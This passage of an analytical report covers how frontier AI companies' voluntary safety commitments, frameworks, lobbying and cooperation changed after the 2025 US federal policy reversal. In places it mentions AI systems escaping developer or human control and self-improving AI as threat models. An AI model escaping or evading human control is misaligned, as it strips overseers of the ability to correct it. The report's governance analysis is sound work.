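The average company satisfied 53% of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 (83%), and Apple, which had signed only that July, scored lowest, with four (13%). The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Membership probably explains little of that gap, since the promises were best suited to frontier developers.

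The signers did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven of them, including Meta, scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but it can't exceed 21% because only five companies scored above zero and none scored above two-thirds.) Companies have good reason not to describe their defenses in detail, but each of the three security indicators was met by at least one company, so the others could probably have disclosed more. The second-lowest average was 34%, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. The watermarking average was high, at 92%, partly because companies that made no images or sound got the points automatically.

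The indicators on information sharing are the most informative about cooperation between rivals. Nine companies showed that they shared information with other companies, and seven belonged to a forum that passes on information about risks, in most cases the Frontier Model Forum. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing with the government, through their testing agreements with the AI Safety Institute. All sixteen companies earned a point for joining a forum, because all belonged to the institute's consortium. Two of the four indicators therefore depended on federal bodies, both of which survived the 2025 reversal. The testing agreements of May 2026 would probably have earned Google and Microsoft the point for sharing with the government too.

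All of these weaknesses date from when the White House still supported the commitments. They were already visible on the first anniversary of the commitments, when the journalist Melissa Heikkilä published a review in MIT Technology Review that Wang and colleagues cite. She found progress on red-teaming and watermarking, but less on information sharing, public reporting and rewards for outsiders. Poor disclosure of security practices in 2026 is therefore not necessarily a result of the reversal.

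We also can't tell from the study how much the promises changed what companies did. For example, all sixteen reported what their models could do, but a company that wants customers would report that anyway.

### Scores after the reversal

Some of the same researchers also run a broader index of what AI companies disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, close to the 37 recorded in 2023, when the index began.

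The lower average in 2025 can't be attributed simply to the change in federal policy, because the index itself also changed. The researchers significantly revised its 100 indicators, adding new ones on how companies acquire data and how people use the models. They also changed the set of companies, adding xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek for the first time, and xAI scored 14. The 2024 average was high in large part because the researchers began asking companies to submit their own reports that year, and companies used them to disclose things they had never published. In 2025 Anthropic and Mistral were among those that sent no report, so the researchers had to collect the information themselves.

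Comparing the same companies in both years removes one of these problems, but the indicators still changed. Amazon fell by 2 points, Anthropic by 5, Google by 6, OpenAI by 14, Meta by 29 and the French company Mistral by 37. The five American companies fell by about 11 points on average, much less than the headline figure did.

The differences between companies are more informative than the average. Amazon and Meta were subject to the same federal policy, yet Meta lost fourteen times as many points. Mistral, whose score fell furthest, is not American. IBM scored 95, the highest in the history of the index. Wan and colleagues conclude that the scores mostly reflect how much each company prioritizes transparency, rather than industry-wide pressures. Much of the index also covers disclosures that no company had promised the White House, such as training data sources and energy use.

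The second index, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), deals more directly with safety. It was published in July and uses evidence up to 3 June. Seven outside experts grade nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+, according to Axios, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

| Company | White House commitments met, end of 2024 (Wang and colleagues) | Transparency score, 2024 to 2025 (Wan and colleagues) | Safety index, July 2026 (Future of Life Institute) |
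|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | Down 14 | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | Down 5 | C+ |
| Google | 77% | Down 6 | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | Not scored | Not graded |
| Amazon | 67% | Down 2 | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | Down 29 | Fourth of nine |
| xAI | Did not sign | 14 out of 100 on first entry | Fail |

The grades show little sign of a collapse. In the previous edition, which Fortune (2025) covered in December, few grades were above a C, and every company got a D or an F for "existential safety", its plans for keeping control of systems more capable than people. In July 2026 the best grade in that category was a C-. The institute campaigns for strong action against AI risks, and Axios notes that several of its reviewers share those concerns, so another panel might have graded less harshly. This bias affects comparisons between editions less than it affects any single grade.

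The clearest decline was in the most demanding promise, the promise to pause, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened, in some cases by making it depend on what competitors did. The reviewers said this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Over the same period, these four companies and xAI published longer, fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union. A law that requires a company to publish a framework can lead to fuller documents with weaker promises, because it lets the company decide how strict the framework is.

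The index also records that the same four companies gradually abandoned their earlier bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026 and began to seek defense contracts. This change had more to do with what the government wanted to buy than with the safety measures it stopped requesting. Federal demand surely contributed, but the change had begun under Biden.

### A deleted page and some late reports

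In early March 2025, the Midas Project noticed that Anthropic had removed the White House commitments from the part of its website that tracks its safety promises. Anthropic replied that it remained committed to them, that the site still described its progress, and that it would add a section showing where its work matched the commitments.

The timing suggests that Anthropic removed the pledge from its website because of the change in federal policy. A company that hoped to work with the new administration had little to gain from displaying a pledge made to the previous one. Competition doesn't explain the removal, because deleting a web page doesn't make a model better or faster to build. But an ordinary reorganization of the site would have looked the same from outside, and Anthropic continued to give the government's testers early access to its models. The removal is evidence of which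 policies were in favor in Washington, but it is very weak evidence about whether Anthropic kept its word.

The safety reports of that spring are a better test, because publishing them took work. In the White House commitments, companies had promised to publish a report on each significant new model the pledge covered. OpenAI released its deep research tool on 2 February and the tool's safety report about three weeks later. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March and published a short report in mid-April. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April without a safety report.

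Google said it had not published a report on Gemini 2.5 Pro because the model was still an experimental release. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 did not need its own report because it was not a frontier model. OpenAI's excuse was better, because the promises of July 2023 covered only models more powerful than the industry frontier, and GPT-4.1 was weaker in many respects than reasoning models OpenAI had already released. Google was advertising Gemini 2.5 Pro as the leader on common benchmarks, and the public could already use it even though Google called it experimental.

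Competition explains these delays better than the reversal does. Developers were releasing major models within weeks of one another, so a company that held a launch until its safety report was finished risked falling behind its rivals. Most of the reports did eventually appear, which suggests that companies were more likely rushed than convinced that nobody in Washington would read them. The strongest evidence is that a similar delay occurred in 2024, when Biden was president and the commitments were still in effect. OpenAI released GPT-4o that May and published its full safety report in August, nearly three months later.

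The reversal may still have made it easier for developers to publish reports late. In 2024 an official could at least have asked OpenAI where the report was, though there is no sign that anyone did.

### Promises that depend on rivals

On 15 April 2025, OpenAI published a new version of its safety framework. It added that OpenAI might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and satisfy itself that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

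OpenAI justified the clause by arguing that a rival's release could change the level of risk in the world. The argument works fairly well for misuse, because refusing to help with a weapon prevents less harm if anyone can get the same help from an unprotected model. It works poorly for the danger that a model escapes its developer's control, because each additional uncontrolled system adds a danger of its own.

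OpenAI added its clause three months after the reversal, but Anthropic already had a similar one. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which Williams and Freund wrote for GovAI, an AI governance research organization, traces how Anthropic's version developed. The first edition of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second edition took effect in October 2024, before Trump's election, and let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was passing, or about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections.

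Google's February 2025 framework had a related condition, which meant that three of the leading developers had tied their safety promises to each other's conduct within about six months. The first did so under Biden. Competition explains these clauses better than the policy reversal does.

Under the October 2024 clause, however, if Anthropic ever lowered its safeguards because of a rival, it would also invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate the danger. That plan was reasonable in October 2024, when the Commerce Department was working on a binding reporting rule, but much less promising by the following spring.

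### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's framework had contained the firmest promise in the industry. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the framework as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic ..." without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Under its if-then rules, if a model reached a certain capability, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon, Anthropic had to apply a stricter set of protections. If it couldn't do so in time, it had to stop. Anthropic called these sets of protections AI Safety Levels and first applied the third, ASL-3, in May 2025.

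Anthropic had been adjusting these rules for some time, as the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) shows. In October 2024 it lengthened the maximum interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, because frequent testing was crowding out better testing. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each level by the time it had built models at the level below. On 14 May 2025, in the same month that ASL-3 came into use, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders.

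Anthropic said it made the May change because few employees could steal a model, and because criminals seeking help with weapons were more likely to trick a public model than to obtain a stolen one. This may be right, but Anthropic made the change just as the old wording was about to become a requirement. Promises about future models are easy to make but take work to keep once the models arrive, and that is enough to explain the change without federal policy or any particular rival.

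Anthropic made the largest revision to its framework on 24 February 2026, with version 3.0. The new version separated measures Anthropic would take whatever other developers did from recommendations for the whole industry. The commitment to pause now applied only in a short list of special cases. ASL-3 protections stayed, and Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. The stronger security needed to stop most governments from stealing a model became a recommendation.

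In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and sometimes internal ones. The reports require outside review only in certain circumstances. Anthropic also promised to publish a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of nonbinding goals. It sets those goals and grades its own progress.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the revision:

- Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but even a large laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high.
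- The political climate was "anti-regulatory", and discussions of safety had "yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level".
- One company could not meet the highest requirements alone. It cited a study by RAND, a research institute, which found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

In public, Anthropic emphasized its rivals. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time, as quoted by Futurism, that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also argues in the policy that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

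Competition alone does not seem to explain this collective action problem, because competition was also fierce in September 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. Anthropic says it expected then that reaching one of its thresholds would lead to joint action. It would publish the evidence and use it to persuade other companies and governments to require the same safeguards. Anthropic meant its promise to act alone to be temporary, but by February 2026 it no longer thought that governments would take over in time.

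This is the clearest case in which a developer names the federal political climate as a reason for weakening a promise, but there are reasons to give that explanation less weight. A company that breaks a promise would rather blame the government than itself, and Biden's officials had never proposed a rule that could have made anyone pause. The technical reason would have applied under any president, because an if-then rule can't work if nobody can tell whether its condition has been met. On balance, competition created the pressure to drop the promise, and the 2025 reversal removed the main hope of relieving that pressure. The reversal probably affected the timing of the decision more than the decision itself.

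### Whether the change mattered

Williams and Freund at first took a rather negative view of the new policy but came to see it more positively. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They argue that once Anthropic concluded it couldn't meet its own requirements, it had three options: stop and fall behind, keep the promise and use the escape clause, or drop the promise and explain why. The second would have given Anthropic a reason to play down how much risk it was adding. The old policy created a similar incentive, because admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced the company to stop. They prefer the third option because they consider it the honest one.

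They also see losses. A pause by a leading developer would have been a credible warning, because the developer would have given up so much, and it might have prompted others to act. A report that calls the risk unacceptable while the company carries on will not have the same effect. Other companies might also copy the retreat without copying the new reports. And if the problem really is collective action, they argue, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation than it has.

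Stuart Russell, a reviewer for the Future of Life Institute, says that AI companies once promised to release new systems only with adequate safety measures and now plan to release them "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". Anthropic's current policy doesn't go that far. The company says it would strongly consider pausing even where it hasn't committed to do so, and it keeps two commitments to delay. The first applies if Anthropic has a clear lead with a model that can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams. The second applies if all competitors that have such models, or will soon have them, can make a strong case that they have contained the catastrophic risks. In that case, Anthropic would delay until its own protections were as good as theirs.

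The second commitment shows how much depends on the starting point. Imagine four developers that can each choose strict or basic safeguards, and that know little about what the others are doing. Under a clause like Anthropic's old one, each starts with strict safeguards and relaxes them only on learning that a rival is careless. Under a clause like the new one, each starts with basic safeguards and tightens them only on strong evidence that all the others are strict. If no evidence arrives, the old clause leaves all four strict and the new one leaves all four basic. (Anthropic's real starting point is higher than "basic", since it has promised to maintain ASL-3.)

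Evidence about rivals therefore matters more under the new policy, but Anthropic admits that it will often have too little of it to know whether a commitment applies. The federal testing institute could supply some of this evidence if it stopped keeping most of its findings confidential.

### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, organized by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. The statement declares that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". It accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself, even as the company warns that such AI could escape human control, and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the center cited the pause commitments Anthropic dropped in February and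 accused the company of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills.

The signers include people who disagree about nearly everything else in AI, such as Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Six days later, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signatures.

The statement is right that Anthropic weakened its pledges, but "quietly" is an unfair description of the February revision, which Anthropic announced with a long explanation. The word better describes the narrowing of its security standard in May 2025, although Anthropic recorded that change too. The statement also singles out Anthropic, which the Future of Life Institute, under Tegmark, had ranked first for safety four months earlier. The signers answer that Anthropic should be held to a higher standard because it alone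 uses a reputation for safety to win investors and staff. Some signers have ties to xAI, a competitor with a worse record. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, and the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, was advising the company on safety when it signed the Seoul commitments.

Anthropic had already responded to similar criticism in September, after a departing researcher accused it of gambling with people's lives. A spokesperson claimed "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports. The company also pointed to its scaling policy, which since February has required it to delay only in the two special cases.

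Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave a fuller defense in October, replying to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the exchange. Amodei defended the changes to the scaling policy as necessary for flexibility and conceded that Anthropic had handled some other matters badly. He then listed things it had done for safety at a commercial cost, including supporting a California safety law when regulation was unpopular, blocking biological misuse aggressively and delaying its Mythos model. He argued more generally that Anthropic can raise the whole industry's standards only if it stays at the frontier.

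Mowshowitz, who is often critical of Anthropic, accepts that these choices were expensive, though he thinks other considerations forced the company into several of them. The choices suggest that Anthropic cares about safety for its own reasons. They are less useful to a rival deciding whether to hold back, because it needs to know what Anthropic will do next, and Anthropic has kept more freedom to decide that later. Anthropic had not restored the old promise by 2 December, when its website still listed the July version of the policy as the latest.

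## What developers said together and apart

A company can change its public statements about safety faster and more easily than its practices. The statements still matter for cooperation, because a developer that hears a rival ask for a rule learns something about how that rival would behave under one. In July 2023, seven developers appeared with Biden and gave the same message about testing and security. After the 2025 reversal, they still agreed on much in public, but more of that agreement concerned electricity, China and the burden of regulation.

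### Sam Altman's two testimonies

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified to the Senate in May 2023 and next appeared before Congress in May 2025. By then, what he wanted from the government had changed a great deal, though his two written statements describe the company's purpose in much the same way. Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, wrote of the "tremendous possibilities for humanity" in safe AI, and Altman (2025), in *Testimony of Sam Altman*, wrote of making sure that AI as capable as people benefits everyone.

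In 2023 Altman told a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee that developers should meet safety requirements, including internal and external testing before release. According to SiliconANGLE (2023), he suggested "licensing or registration requirements" for models above a certain level of sophistication. A company that has to register a model only informs the government, while one that needs a license has to wait for permission. Altman was willing to accept licensing. The policy analyst Peter Wildeford, quoted in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, recalls him proposing an agency that could "take that license away" from a company that failed to meet safety standards.

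Two years later, according to Wildeford, Altman said that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous". Fortune (2025) reported that he also stressed that ill-considered rules must not slow America down. Most of the senators were friendly and deferential.

The hearings had different subjects, which accounts for some of the change. The 2023 hearing was part of a series on AI oversight, while the 2025 hearing, before the Commerce Committee, was called "Winning the AI Race". *A Live Look* guesses that Altman was simply representing his business and trying to "fit in with the vibes". Still, he proposed licensing in 2023 and warned against requiring approval before release in 2025, and the two policies are nearly the same.

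The reversal can't explain the whole move, because OpenAI had started to resist binding rules before it. In August 2024, while Biden was still president, the company opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill, and argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models instead. It had also been easy to call for licensing in 2023, when Congress was nowhere near creating it. The earlier, more cautious message came from industry too. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, found that participants in the 2023 and 2024 oversight hearings overwhelmingly represented the technology industry and worked to shape how lawmakers understood AI's past, present and future.

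In 2025, Altman testified alongside Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and the heads of the chipmaker AMD and the cloud company CoreWeave. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, describes all four as urging lawmakers to take a hands-off approach. So two frontier developers, OpenAI and Microsoft, presented a common position to Congress that spring, but they had switched from asking for oversight to asking for less of it.

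Support for testing survived from the 2023 position. The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* describes a later visit on which Altman asked for funding for the Commerce Department to test models but opposed requiring officials to approve them. Since the reversal, OpenAI has fairly consistently supported evaluation and disclosure, as long as developers don't need government approval to release a model.

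### Five requests to the White House

The companies' submissions to the AI Action Plan consultation are comparable because they all answered the same request. The White House accepted comments from 6 February to 15 March 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta each sent their own. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' joint safety body, also filed a response for its members, which were these five companies and Amazon.

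These documents are requests to an administration that had already made its preferences clear, so they are better evidence of what each company hoped to get than of what it believed. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied 2,664 comments on 40 federal AI consultations and found that businesses cited less evidence than other commenters did in comments of the same length. The study covers businesses of all kinds, so it doesn't show whether frontier developers cited more evidence than businesses in general.

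| Company | Severe risks | Federal testing | State laws | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Weapons and cyber risks, as matters of national security | Voluntary, in return for benefits | Exempt companies that take part in testing | Ban Huawei chips; more countries with free access to American ones |
| Anthropic | Biological weapons and cyberattacks, with dramatic advances expected in two to four years | Keep the AI Safety Institute; require tests if evidence shows critical risks | No request | Tighter chip controls |
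| Google | Policy had paid too much attention to risks | Shared protocols, developed with industry and allied countries | Override those on frontier models | "Balanced" export controls |
| Microsoft | Trust, security and fraud using deepfakes | Proper funding for NIST | Rules by sector, based on existing law | More countries with free access to chips; stronger enforcement |
| Meta | Did not use the word "safety" | Supported through the Forum | Override them | No export controls on open models |

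Anthropic and Google were furthest apart on severe risks. Anthropic (2025) reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its newest model, showed "concerning improvements" in its ability to help with parts of biological weapons development, and said the American and British institutes had helped confirm this. The company expected AI systems with the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners as early as late 2026. Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) complained that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks" and welcomed the change under Trump. Google did support work with national laboratories on chemical, biological and nuclear risks, so the two companies disagreed more about how worried officials should be than about what officials should study.

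The journalist Casey Newton's *America crafts an AI action plan* reports that the word "safety" did not appear in Meta's filing and appeared once each in Google's and OpenAI's, though OpenAI's uses it at least three times. Newton, who disclosed that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, compared that company to a dog owner hiding a pill in peanut butter, because it presented nearly all its concerns as matters of national security. That is a fair description of the filing, and the approach was probably good tactics, since the finished Action Plan justified its tests of frontier models on the same grounds.

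### Testing in exchange for relief from the states

In its filing, OpenAI (2025) asked for a single "front door" to the federal government, perhaps a redesigned AI Safety Institute, where companies could have their models tested on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". In return, participants would get classified intelligence about threats, an easier route to government contracts and protection from state laws on the security of frontier models. OpenAI counted 781 AI bills in the states that year. It admitted in a footnote that only Congress could override state laws.

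Chris Lehane, who signed the filing, said more bluntly in an interview reported by Insurance Journal (2025) that part of the incentive ought to be that "you don't have to go through the state stuff". Meyer (2025), in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*, noted that OpenAI and most of its peers had already voluntarily promised Biden much of this testing. OpenAI was offering to continue something it already did, but now wanted relief from state rules in return.

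As written, though, the bargain would get around the free-rider problem. The exemption would go to participating companies, so a developer that refused federal testing would still face state law. State legislatures would then pose the threat of regulation that the federal government had dropped, and each company would have its own reason to sign up, whatever its rivals did. But the filing also asked the government to "guarantee" that state legislation would not undermine America's lead in AI. If Congress had met that request by overriding the state laws for everyone, companies would have had much less reason to take the tests.

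Google asked for the broader version, in which federal law would override state laws affecting frontier models, with no condition about testing. Meta also wanted state laws overridden and warned of an "unworkable regulatory environment". Anthropic did not ask for relief from state AI laws in its filing, and it was the only one of the five to say that the government might eventually have to make testing compulsory. It said that developers "should be required" to test for critical national security risks if evidence showed that AI systems posed them, and that the government first needed the capacity to gather that evidence.

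All five companies agreed that America had to stay ahead of China, but each recommended a policy that suited its business. Anthropic, which sold no chips and ran no worldwide cloud service, wanted to stop exports of Nvidia's H20 chip to China and to reduce the number of chips that many other countries could buy without a license. Google, which sells cloud services abroad, complained that Biden's last export rule put "disproportionate burdens" on American providers. Microsoft wanted more countries in the group with unlimited access to chips. Meta, which gives its models away for anyone to download, argued that controls on such models would let Chinese companies like DeepSeek set the world's standard. OpenAI asked for a ban on Chinese AI models that created security risks, and the ban would have removed some of its competitors.

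### What they could say together

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response* (2025) seems to omit everything its six member companies disagreed about. It does not mention state laws, compulsory tests or chip exports. The companies did ask the government to keep funding the science of AI safety and to continue voluntary testing before and after release, because officials have knowledge of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons that "does not exist outside of government". They also wanted American officials to work more closely with foreign testers such as the British institute.

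The Forum sent this filing on 14 March 2025, a month after Vance's speech in Paris and while the future of the federal testing institute was still in doubt. The White House had set the subject and deadline by holding a consultation, but no official drafted the filing. It uses the word "safety" eight times. Meta backed it through the Forum but left the word out of its own, much longer filing. Perhaps filing jointly gave the six companies some protection, because a company that praised safety alone could more easily be singled out as a critic of the president.

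*The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard working paper by Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), is the main systematic analysis of the consultation and covers all 10,068 responses. The researchers used a Google language model to sort each response by type of organization and assign it up to two of six "worldviews", such as accelerationist, safety advocate or national security hawk. In a trial, this model and one from OpenAI agreed on the worldview about 85% of the time. The researchers discarded 485 responses as unserious or too vague, which left 16 from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and investors, and 9,318 from everyone else. They also read 45 responses closely themselves, including all 16 from the large companies.

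One analysis of the industry's responses concluded that the industry "does not speak with one voice". It classed OpenAI, Meta and Amazon as accelerationists, who want speed and few rules. Microsoft and IBM mostly talked about trust and voluntary standards. Advocacy for safety was largely absent, with Anthropic the notable exception.

That matches the filings, but the paper makes Anthropic sound more radical than it was. It describes the company as calling for mandatory evaluations and gives the condition little prominence. It also describes Anthropic as warning that the theft of one model could "collapse the export control regime", where the filing's wording is "significantly harm". The sorting by worldview was also biased toward finding national security hawks, because the researchers told the model to class any response that stressed American leadership that way, and the White House had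 asked specifically how to keep America dominant. The consultation can't show a change over time because there is no equivalent set of filings from 2023 to compare it with.

The Action Plan, published in July, gave most of the companies something they had asked for. Anthropic welcomed the plan's support for safety testing and said many of the recommendations reflected its own, but it still wanted strict export controls and transparency standards. At this stage, the developers disagreed in the way companies in any industry do when they lobby a new government.

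### Anthropic becomes the target

The disagreement turned hostile in October. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, published an essay about his fear of what AI systems were becoming. On 14 October, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, replied on the social network X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was using fear to bend regulation in its own favour. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a wave of state laws that he said was hurting start-ups.

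Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered a week later with a statement that mostly stressed where he and the administration agreed. He mentioned Anthropic's work for the Defense Department and the company's praise for the Action Plan. He said that Anthropic preferred a single national standard and had supported SB 53, a California transparency law, only because Congress had not produced one. On start-ups, he noted that companies with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt from the law's main duties.

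The exemption is a good reply to the claim about start-ups, but it doesn't refute the wider charge, since a company can also use rules to burden competitors of its own size. Anthropic would have had to follow the rules too, however. Whether or not the charge was fair, other developers could see that a senior official had publicly attacked a company for asking for the kind of oversight that Altman had recommended to the Senate in 2023.

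By then, developers and their leaders were also funding opposing political groups. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a campaign fund that may raise unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates), had launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. It wanted a single, light national framework instead of separate state rules. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave in a personal capacity. Meta set up its own funds to influence state elections. On the other side, Brad Carson, who had defended the federal testing institute that spring, founded Public First with a former Republican congressman, Chris Stewart, to support candidates who favored AI safeguards. Anthropic gave Public First's advocacy arm $20 million in February 2026.

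These donations are better evidence of the companies' positions than the consultation, because they cost money. They also made a joint message to Congress harder to imagine, since a lawmaker told that "the industry" wanted something could reasonably ask which part of it did.

### The dispute with the Defense Department

Anthropic's next conflict was over a Defense Department contract. In July 2025 the department had given Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each. By early 2026 it wanted to use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human control. On 27 February 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would label the company a supply chain risk. The label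 stops defense contractors from using a company's products in their military work, and officials normally keep it for suppliers that a foreign adversary might control.

This came close to testing whether developers would show restraint together. If every developer had refused the same two uses, the department could not have turned to another. But xAI had already accepted the "any lawful purpose" terms, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department on the evening of 27 February.

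OpenAI's role is hard to judge. Altman had said he shared Anthropic's two limits, and OpenAI said its agreement included them. He asked the department to offer the same terms to every company and argued that it should not treat Anthropic as a supply chain risk. But OpenAI also took over some of Anthropic's business within hours, which Altman later conceded had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

Microsoft gave more formal support when Anthropic sued in March, filing a brief that asked the court to put the government's measures on hold. Microsoft had its own reasons, since it sold Anthropic's models to its customers, had agreed to invest up to $5 billion in the company, and is itself a large defense contractor. More than thirty employees of OpenAI and Google, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, also filed a brief in a personal capacity. Hundreds of people at the two companies had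 earlier signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, asking their own leaders to hold to the same limits.

The employees were more united than their companies. They had less to lose from angering a customer, and many had worked with people now at rival firms. The government brought about this solidarity by threatening a developer, not by convening developers.

### The calls for a slowdown

On 28 July 2026, employees again spoke out before their companies did. More than 1,100 people who worked at AI companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, in which they asked the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. The signers did not ask their employers to stop, and probably had little hope that any one company would.

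In September, Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him. Sixteen months earlier, Altman had urged senators not to let regulation slow American AI down. Musk's company had not joined the White House commitments. In February of the same year as his call, Anthropic had dropped most of its promise to pause, partly because of its rivals, and a slowdown that covered every developer was an obvious way to address that problem.

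Amodei gave details in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He proposed legislation that would make frontier developers assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their companies. The government could block a risky training run. A developer that had built a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. He opposed a general pause.

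The waiting period is the most original part. It would slow the loop in which each model speeds up work on its successor, and give testers a couple of months to find out what the new model can do, without keeping the product from customers. The power to block training goes further than the license Altman suggested in 2023, because the government could step in before a model existed.

Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that Sacks again used the term "regulatory capture", this time for the plan for a slowdown. In October 2025 the charge had been aimed at Anthropic alone, but the heads of three competitors had endorsed the general aim of this plan. That makes it less plausible that Anthropic was trying to handicap its rivals, and more plausible that the plan would protect the leading companies together from newcomers. Whether it did would depend largely on whether the law exempted developers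 well behind the frontier, as California's had exempted companies with lower revenue. The plan would only partly answer the Center for AI Safety's November statement, since it would limit the race to build self-improving AI without requiring Anthropic to leave it.

### Coordinated or parallel?

The September statements look more parallel than coordinated. One man called for a slowdown and three others supported the call. They did not publish a joint text, although the Frontier Model Forum's members had done so in March 2025, and they differed on points that would matter in any agreement. Amodei wanted an antitrust waiver before companies held safety talks, while Altman said the work need not wait for one. Altman had also told Congress to fund testing without requiring approvals, which is hard to reconcile with a government power to block training. His support in September for a slowdown doesn't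 show that he would accept Amodei's bill.

Some chatbot subscribers sued the four leaders' companies on 18 September, alleging an illegal agreement. But competitors can say similar things in the same month because they are reacting to the same events. All four leaders had watched their models become much better at hacking and AI research since the spring. The title of Amodei's November essay also echoes that of the employees' letter, so he may have been following the mood among staff at his own company and others.

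The White House did not organize any of this, although it was dealing closely with the developers again by then. The September statements came before the 2026 accord, the voluntary pact that six companies signed at the White House on 29 September. Common public messages about severe risks thus resumed without an official to draft them, which suggests that they don't need a government convener. However, both the employees and Amodei addressed their requests for a binding slowdown to the government, because no company could impose one on its rivals.

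Apart from the accord, little visible action had followed by early December. Amodei's proposals had not been carried out. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published the same month Altman backed the slowdown, kept the goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. That goal is consistent with Altman's position if he supported a slowdown that would bind everyone at once. But rivals could then learn from his statement only what OpenAI might accept under a law, and almost nothing about what it would do without one.

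## Industry-run safety cooperation after January 2025

A developer gives up more by telling a competitor about a weakness in its own model than by having its chief executive endorse a slowdown. After January 2025, no federal official was pressing developers to share such information with one another, so the sharing that continued is the closest thing to a test of what they do for their own reasons. The test is imperfect because most of the sharing went through the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' joint safety body, and the White House had a part in the Forum's origins.

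### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Forum on 26 July 2023, five days after they announced the first White House commitments, which called for such a body. AIwire's *Frontier Model Forum* described it as a coalition of four of the seven companies that had met the president the week before. Amazon and Meta, the only members added since the launch, joined on 20 May 2024, the day before Britain and South Korea announced the Seoul commitments, which both companies signed.

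No company seems to have joined the Frontier Model Forum since the reversal. In June 2026, the Forum's executive director listed the same six members for Congress (Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*), and *Publications*, the Forum's list of its papers and news through the end of July, mentions no new member. The reversal can't be the whole reason, because the Forum had also gained no members in the last eight months of Biden's term.

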